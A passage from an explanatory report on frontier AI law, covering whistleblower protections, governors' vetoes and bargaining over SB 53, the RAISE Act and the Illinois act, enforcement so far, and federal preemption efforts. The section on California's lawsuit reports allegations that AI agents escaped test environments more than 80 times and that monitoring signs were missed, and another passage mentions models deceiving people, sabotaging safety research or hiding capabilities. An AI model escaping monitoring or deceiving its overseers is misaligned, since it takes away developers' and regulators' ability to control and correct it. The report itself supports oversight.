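| EU, lawful danger | No, unless it breaches the AI Act | Same | Same |
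| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill), either problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sales engineer's position in California is the least satisfactory. Customers may show her dangerous model behaviour that the safety team has never seen, but she has no clear protection for reporting it unless someone has broken a rule. Her best argument would be that she is responsible for "addressing" the risk because she handles customers' safety complaints.

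An individual contractor who tests models has a better case for protection under SB 53 than commentary on the law suggests. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing models is part of a frontier developer's usual business, so many individual testers might count as employees, although the code has exceptions for some professionals and for contracts between businesses. This argument fails for employees of an outside evaluation firm. The developer could end that firm's contract after an unwelcome report, and SB 53 would give neither the firm nor its staff a claim.

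### Warnings to the press, the public and outside experts

SB 53 protects covered employees only when they make disclosures to the recipients listed in the statute. Telling a journalist does not qualify, nor does posting on social media, even if someone in the Attorney General's office reads the post. Tech Policy Press incorrectly describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". LawAI notes that the law makes no express exception for imminent danger.

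If the evaluator reports to the Attorney General and posts the same information online later that day, she is still protected for the report, but the company can say that it dismissed her for the post. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a public breach of a confidentiality agreement might well provide that evidence.

The EU directive allows a worker to go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Developers would object that a published account could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Those are good reasons to try the authorities first, but they are less persuasive once the authorities have failed to respond, particularly in California, where officials need not investigate or answer a report.

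OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 showed that the same limit applies to outside experts. OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak replied that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch.

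Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The text of SB 53 supports him on the law, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a qualifying danger or violation with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. The published accounts do not establish that they did.

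His second point is more debatable. A company needs some control over who receives details of its infrastructure, and Bloomberg reported that such details were among the information at issue. But developers increasingly invite outside evaluators, and an employee who works with them has to judge how frank to be. A narrow rule could protect what she tells an evaluator appointed by the company about the matter they were appointed to examine.

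### Known use

No reports through SB 53's whistleblower channels are publicly known. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and internal complaints stay inside the company. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, but need not include complaints made only to the company or reports from other staff under section 1102.5.

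Nolan reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents involving its models. This gives OpenAI employees in California, including those who are not covered employees, another protected way to disclose evidence that they reasonably believe reveals a violation of the law.

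## What governors and presidents change by signing, vetoing or bargaining

Three governors decided which of these duties became law. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a demanding frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed a bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's bill as the legislature passed it.

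Bargaining with governors explains much of what these laws require. But a governor's signature doesn't guarantee strong enforcement, because governors don't bring the penalty cases and their signing statements have little legal force.

### An executive's options

A governor can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. If the governor does nothing, the bill usually becomes law after a deadline, so a governor who dislikes a popular bill can avoid both endorsing it and fighting over a veto.

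| Executive | Time to decide | If the deadline passes | Vote needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of California | 12 days, or about a month at the end of a year's session | Bill becomes law | Two-thirds of each house |
| Governor of New York | 10 days, excluding Sundays, or 30 days after final adjournment | Bill becomes law, but dies if the legislature has finally adjourned | Two-thirds of each house |
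| Governor of Illinois | 60 days | Bill becomes law | Three-fifths of each house |
| US president | 10 days, excluding Sundays | Bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and can't receive a veto | Two-thirds of each house |

Governors can also ask for changes. The Illinois constitution lets the governor return a bill with specific amendments, which the legislature can accept by a simple majority. New York governors reach the same result informally, through a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one containing the agreed changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any predecessor.

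New York's timetable strengthens the governor's bargaining position. The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not deliver it to Governor Kathy Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her ten days to sign or veto it began on 9 December. The sponsors therefore had less than two weeks to reach a deal, and a veto would have forced them to start again in the new year.

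### California's veto and signature

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the Attorney General and keep the ability to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

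In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether a company used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what models could do.

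He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom then convened experts in the Joint California AI Policy Working Group. Its report, published in June 2025, called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The report also recommended a system for reporting adverse events. Those ideas form the core of SB 53. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill.

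Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 can't have been decisive, because it applies equally to SB 53. Both bills cover models according to the computing power used to train them and take no account of where companies deploy them, and SB 53's revenue test focuses the heavier duties even more narrowly on large companies. The objection was still a serious one, as Kaplan's figures on efficient Claude models later showed.

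The larger change was that SB 53 left out any enforceable duty to take reasonable care and any requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Newsom could reasonably say that a flawed threshold matters less when a law mostly requires disclosure. If so, he objected to the threshold because of the duties attached to it, and someone who read only the veto message would have wrongly predicted that he would reject any bill based on computing power.

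Lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it reached the governor, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a way to support innovation while protecting the public.

Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that the bill would improve the state's ability to respond to critical safety incidents, "empowering the state to act quickly". But the statute gives officials no power to order a developer to act. Government Technology, a trade publication that quoted the message, also wrongly reported that SB 53 contains a $100 million investment test.

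Newsom's veto was a poor predictor of his later position. His September 2026 order, reported by Kuang, moved towards the bill he had rejected by reviving its "kill switch" idea.

### How New York's bill changed

Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to delete the whole RAISE Act and replace it with the text of California's SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…* first reported this, citing two anonymous sources who had seen the governor's edits. The broad account is reliable because Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) drew on the proposed text and found that it closely followed SB 53.

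The table compares four stages of the negotiation. The first column follows the New York State Senate's text of the bill passed in June 2025, and the last follows its text of the 2026 rewrite.

| | Bill as passed | Governor's opening proposal | Signing memo | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for covered companies | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in revenue | Not mentioned | Over $500 million in revenue |
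| Reporting window | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trigger | Learning of the incident, or a reasonable belief | Only once an incident has definitely happened | A determination | A determination, or a reasonable belief |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | A new office | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
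| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million |

#### What the sponsors kept and lost

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back the 72-hour window and the reasonable-belief trigger. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they also won the new office and tighter wording on safety frameworks. A New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas under Hochul's proposal it would have had to describe only how it "approaches" each one. This makes a vague framework slightly harder to defend, though the developer still chooses its own measures.

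Their largest loss was the rule that a developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, the Attorney General could have asked a court to judge the model itself and block its release. The final law mostly lets a court judge the developer's documents and whether it kept its own promises. As Lapowsky points out, California's wording does not stop a company from releasing a model that has failed its safety tests. A developer would break the law only if its framework had ruled out such a release.

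There is a fair argument for dropping the ban. In her memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable. Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, with evidence of what went wrong. A developer would have had to apply this one before release, facing a large penalty if a court later disagreed. A narrower ban, for example on releasing a model that had failed a specified test, could have met the objection.

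The rewrite also removed some less prominent provisions. The first bill required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It gave the Attorney General access to safety protocols without the public version's redactions, except those that federal law required. It also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's output, a technique called knowledge distillation, and had spent more than $5 million on computing power. One of Lapowsky's sources said dropping this provision let China "off the hook", because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reportedly trained models this way.

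#### The signing memo

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a day before her deadline. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a client note from Davis Wright Tremaine, reproduces much of her signing memo, listed as Approval Memo 76 in the legislative database BillTrack50.

The memo is misleading about the bargain. Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications", although they replaced every operative section of the bill. She also listed the 72-hour rule among the requirements that the agreement was "adding", but the legislature had put a 72-hour rule in the bill in June, and her opening proposal would have removed it. Someone who read only the memo would conclude that the governor had strengthened the reporting duty.

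She also wrote that if an unaffiliated company had modified a model, the original developer could describe the limits of its own knowledge in its incident report. The final reporting section has no such provision, but developers can presumably still do this because nothing in the law forbids it.

#### A signed law and an unsigned promise

A chapter amendment depends on trust because the original bill becomes law as soon as the governor signs it, while the promised changes still need a vote. The RAISE Act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026, but Hochul didn't sign the rewrite until 27 March. The original act, including its ban on risky deployment and its $10 million penalty, was therefore apparently in force for eight days, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

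#### Who influenced the governor?

Lapowsky reported that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of Hochul's edits, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect government decisions.

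This evidence does not show that lobbying caused the rewrite. Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the state's main technology industry group, had requested, and Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul also had her own reason to copy SB 53. In a statement quoted by Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government did nothing. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result because it reduced differences between states.

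Both sponsors called the outcome a victory. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said they had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. Even the governor's opening proposal would have done more than a veto, because it would have given a second attorney general the power to sue. The final law goes further, with a much shorter reporting window. One of Lapowsky's sources had therefore been too harsh in arguing that signing the governor's version would differ little from vetoing the bill, since California already imposed the same duties on the same companies.

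### Illinois: a signature with the developers' support

Pritzker had less room to bargain and apparently demanded no changes. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and reached him on 26 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Overriding a veto would have taken 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate. Legislators do not always vote to override a governor of their own party, but with majorities this large, his signature is weaker evidence of personal commitment than Newsom's or Hochul's.

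Governor Pritzker signed ten days later. At the ceremony, he accused Congress and the president of being "captive to special interests" that profit from the absence of rules (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He said the state wanted "innovation with security" (JURIST, 2026, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*).

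OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models became more powerful. OpenAI's representative Caitlin Niedermeyer gave a different reason, telling a Senate committee in April that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. OpenAI had also supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some liability, so its support for this bill is weak evidence that it wanted strict rules in general.

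Most of the Illinois act added little work for these companies because California already required the same documents. The yearly independent audit was a new burden. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The two developers accepted the audit anyway, perhaps because they believed in it or expected it to burden competitors more.

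Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework. A company could therefore pass the audit while releasing a dangerous model if its framework allowed the release.

News reports on the signing contain errors that matter to anyone checking compliance. Dougherty puts the property-damage threshold at $1 million and the effective date in 2028, but the statute sets the threshold at $1 billion and takes effect on 1 January 2027. JURIST gives the thresholds from the first version of New York's law.

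### Other vetoes, and the president

No other governor appears to have vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2025 or 2026, or let one become law unsigned. Governors did veto other kinds of AI bills. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed one on high-risk AI systems in March 2025, and in November 2026 Hochul vetoed one that would have required generative AI services to warn users that their answers might be wrong.

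*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it. Hochul wrote that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach", might violate free-speech protections, and would have covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual. Her complaint that the RAISE Act lacked specificity was similar, but she agreed to sign that bill in return for amendments, whereas she vetoed this one outright.

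A federal law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. His statements on AI in autumn 2026 were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

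The last statement is the clearest, but he made it to an international audience and may have been thinking mainly of foreign or global rules. He has also long wanted a single national standard. In December 2025, Lapowsky reported, he promised an executive order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give him part of that by displacing state laws on incident reporting, but its daily penalties and emergency shutdown orders are much harder to reconcile with his remarks in November. On this evidence, he is more likely to sign a light federal law that overrides the states than the bill as introduced.

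The president could also let a bill die without giving reasons. If Congress passed a bill in its last days before early January, then adjourned in a way that prevented him from returning it, the bill would die unless he signed it. Congress could not override this "pocket veto", so supporters would have to start again in the next Congress.

### Does a signature predict enforcement?

#### Who decides to sue

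Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from their governors. Under the frontier AI laws, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and the governor who signed the law can't force or stop a case, whether or not the governor supported the law.

At the federal level, by contrast, the president appoints the US Attorney General and can dismiss him or her. Presidents also sometimes issue signing statements that tell agencies how to apply a law or declare part of it unconstitutional. A president's signature would therefore be a better indication of how a law will be enforced than a governor's, especially if it came with such a statement. The FRONTIER Act makes enforcement less dependent on the president by letting participating state attorneys general sue as well.

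#### What governors control

Governors influence enforcement mainly through the offices that receive incident reports. They appoint the heads of California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois emergency management agency, and propose the agencies' budgets. If officials in California decide that an event is not a critical safety incident, as they did with the Hugging Face intrusion, the Attorney General may never receive a report of it.

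The New York negotiations increased the governor's influence. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have sent every incident report to the Attorney General, who is elected separately. The final law sends the reports to an office under an official the governor appoints. That office must consider forwarding the reports but doesn't have to forward them.

That office also gained a power that neither the first bill nor SB 53 provides. Under section 1429 of the New York State Senate text, it may consider requiring more information from developers, including what they learn after a critical safety incident, so it could add the follow-up reports that the statute lacks. Depending on how strictly the governor wants the law enforced, the office could use this power to make New York's law tougher than California's without a new vote, or leave it unused.

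#### What a signing statement is worth in court

A signing statement does not bind a court. Judges begin with the statute's words, which a governor can't change by describing them differently. But New York judges sometimes cite a governor's approval memorandum when a statute is unclear, so Hochul's memo has some relevance.

The memo could come up in a dispute over when New York's 72 hours begin. It mentions only a "determination" that an incident has occurred, which helps a developer arguing that the 72 hours began with its safety committee's decision. But the legislature has since repealed and replaced the bill that the memo accompanied, and the replacement expressly adds reasonable belief as a trigger. City & State reported in December that the agreement already covered reasonable belief, so the memo was probably an incomplete summary. A court should give it very little weight on this point.

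#### Did the industry accept the laws because they are weak?

When a governor signs a negotiated bill, the signature may mainly show that legislators first made the law acceptable to the companies it covers. New York's final text offers some support for this view, because the legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. A company that already publishes such a document can support a law requiring one without changing much. But unlike a voluntary commitment, the law makes the practice compulsory and lets the state penalise a company that breaks its own promises.

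Other provisions fit this explanation less well. Berman and Oberfield describe "strong efforts" to extend New York's reporting window to as many as 15 days, which failed. Illinois legislators kept the audit despite TechNet's opposition. The industry lost both of these arguments, though it won most of those about penalties and bans.

A state may still enforce an undemanding law strictly. A developer that publicly endorsed the Illinois act would find it awkward to call it unreasonable when the Attorney General sues. An official may also find it easier to bring a case over a clearly missed deadline than over an "unreasonable risk" that experts can dispute for years. But low penalties reduce what the state can gain from winning, which may make a case less worthwhile.

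### California after Newsom

Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves office on 4 January 2027, and Xavier Becerra is due to succeed him. In September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, both considered AI safety important, but neither would commit to the guidelines Newsom had just issued. Becerra may have declined for reasons other than opposition to them. He was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021, so he knows the office that would bring cases under SB 53.

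California Governor Gavin Newsom is trying to do more on AI regulation before he leaves office. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 2 December that he planned an executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect quickly, and that he wanted the state ready to regulate more strictly. Some of the rules he has in mind have not yet passed the legislature.

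Newsom has relied on executive orders for much of his AI policy since 2023, according to Daily Bruin's *California’s AI regulations could shift with November governor’s race, experts say* (2026). Those orders will be the easiest part of his record to reverse, because the new governor can withdraw them on his first day. He can't withdraw SB 53, so developers' duties and the Attorney General's power to sue will continue unless the legislature changes them. But he can replace the leaders of the Office of Emergency Services, who could take a broader or narrower view of what counts as a critical safety incident. He can also sign or veto any bills that follow from Newsom's November recommendations on emergency shutdowns.

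### Evidence to look for

This handover offers a rough test of how much a governor's support matters. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps its AI staff and reads the law as before, and the Attorney General continues to investigate developers, that would suggest enforcement doesn't depend much on who signed the law. If the office's work changed sharply under Becerra while the Attorney General's did not, governors would seem to matter mainly through the agencies they control.

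California's new governor must propose a budget by 10 January 2027, but Newsom's staff will have prepared most of it, so the May revision will be a better early guide to Becerra's priorities. A request for staff who can assess incident reports would be stronger evidence of those priorities than another speech about safety. In New York, the equivalent evidence would be a regulation under section 1429 that required developers to send follow-up information after an incident.

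The first penalty cases will help show whether the laws require anything new of developers. If attorneys general sue only over missing web pages and late forms, the laws may have done little more than write existing company practice into statute. A case over a concealed incident or a broken safety promise would be stronger evidence that the laws constrain developers, particularly if other companies then changed their testing or release decisions.

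A lack of cases would be harder to interpret, because companies might be complying, officials might not be looking, or no reportable incident might have occurred. The most useful comparison would be with incidents that outsiders reveal. If one clearly met the statutory definition, observers could check whether the developer had reported it on time and, if not, whether the Attorney General had acted.

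## Enforcement so far and the federal effort to replace state laws

No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under a frontier AI law. Only California's law is in force. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, but he relied on much older laws. The White House and members of Congress are trying to replace the state laws, which no court has yet interpreted.

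### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August, within weeks of the intrusion, attorneys general from a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, so its officials presumably had general consumer protection law in mind.

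Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. No case against Anthropic has followed.

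California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, as polluting a river does. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

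He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its monitoring. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

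No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The 80 incidents are the best evidence so far of how much California's reporting rules leave out. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of them as a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a court understood "loss of control" as Bonta does, the act would have required a report within 72 hours for each incident involving a frontier model.

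#### Why use older laws?

Bonta has not explained the choice, but the remedies are one likely reason. SB 53 lets him ask for civil penalties, while the older laws also let him ask a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges. The older laws also don't require him to prove that the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI has not published how many they took.

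The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each of 100,000 customers who had read a misleading safety claim, the total could reach $500 million.

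Bonta could still try to add a claim under SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and if those include its frontier AI framework, the same facts might support a penalty under that law.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first known complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

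*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework calls for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

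OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which its tests had not found in this model. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

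One critic, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Another, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

Whether OpenAI complied depends on what its framework required on the day of the release. A developer may change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A note in a safety report might explain the old text, but it is doubtful that it could change it. Good faith would help OpenAI less here than in a dispute over a false statement, because the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover breaking a framework. Still, a judge may hesitate to penalise a company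 for a plausible reading of its own ambiguous framework.

Nolan mentions fines that could run into millions of dollars. That would require several violations, since the cap for each is $1 million.

In September, the group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This would be easier to prove than the February allegation because a court would only have to decide whether OpenAI had promised a document and whether it had published one, not how autonomous a model was.

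Bonta's office has not announced any action on either complaint. In February, a representative told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### How much does the silence show?

Civil lawsuits are normally public, so the lack of a known penalty case under SB 53 is good evidence that Bonta has not brought one. The lack of known incident reports is much weaker evidence that none have been filed, because the state can keep reports from journalists, and developers have little reason to mention them.

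An empty public record could therefore mean that developers are complying fully, that they are concealing incidents, or that they have had none to report. The public also may not learn of an investigation unless the Attorney General announces it, as he did with OpenAI. California's first annual summary of incidents could narrow the possibilities slightly, because a count above zero would show that developers use the reporting system.

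### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois can't bring cases until their laws take effect on 1 January. New York has an enforcement unit under its Attorney General and an oversight office that is registering developers. Illinois does not appear to have announced anything comparable, though its developers have another year before the framework and audit duties begin.

In Europe, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any provider. It is known to have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions, and Stanciuc reported that it was assessing their replies and that formal investigations might follow. It also has OpenAI's incident report on the German wiki, which remains the clearest public example of a filing under any of these regimes.

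Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is failing to act. Before fining a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

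### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It declared a policy of a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous.
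- States with laws on that list could lose part of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and other agencies could attach similar conditions to discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to preempt. It is doubtful that Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission that authority over AI models. The order also did little to discourage the states. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it was issued, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act the following summer.

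The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. In the nearest case, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court in December 2025 to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

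#### Could a federal lawsuit succeed?

The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. This argument would be difficult to make because in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also treats Californian developers no better than developers based elsewhere, which helps its defence.

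Free speech is a more promising ground for a challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework likewise forces it to state opinions on a disputed subject. Incident reporting requirements are easier to defend because the reports mostly record facts, such as the date of a theft and the injury that followed, and governments have long required companies to report accidents.

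A state that lost broadband money under the funding conditions could also argue that Congress, which controls federal spending, never made the money depend on state AI laws. A poorer state might still drop a bill rather than risk losing the money. The threat is less persuasive in California, where the largest developers are based and the legislature has kept writing stricter bills.

### The Great American AI Act draft

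Congress could override state AI laws, which the president can't do. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office, in a companion document, said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers that state attorneys general could still enforce. The article notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also override California's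 training-data law, which xAI is challenging, and part of another on watermarking AI content.

The three-year limit matters, even though three years is a long time in this field, because preemption usually makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it. If Congress let the provision expire, states could probably start enforcing their old laws again.

The sponsors never formally introduced the draft. Seven weeks later, the same six representatives, three from each party, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act instead.

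### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft did. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. The office's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as targets, and mentions no expiry date.

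The better reading is that state duties on these subjects would end. The word "new" could be read to protect laws already in force, but that would defeat the purpose given in the summary.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who deploy or use AI, laws protecting children, and control over their own purchasing. The table compares the likely effects of the two proposals.

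| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, frameworks and audits | Displaced for three years | Displaced |
| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Displaced, with a federal replacement | Uncertain, with no federal replacement |
| California's training-data law | Displaced for three years | Probably kept |
| Negligence and unfair competition law | Probably kept | Kept |
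| State power to halt a model's training | Displaced for three years | Uncertain |

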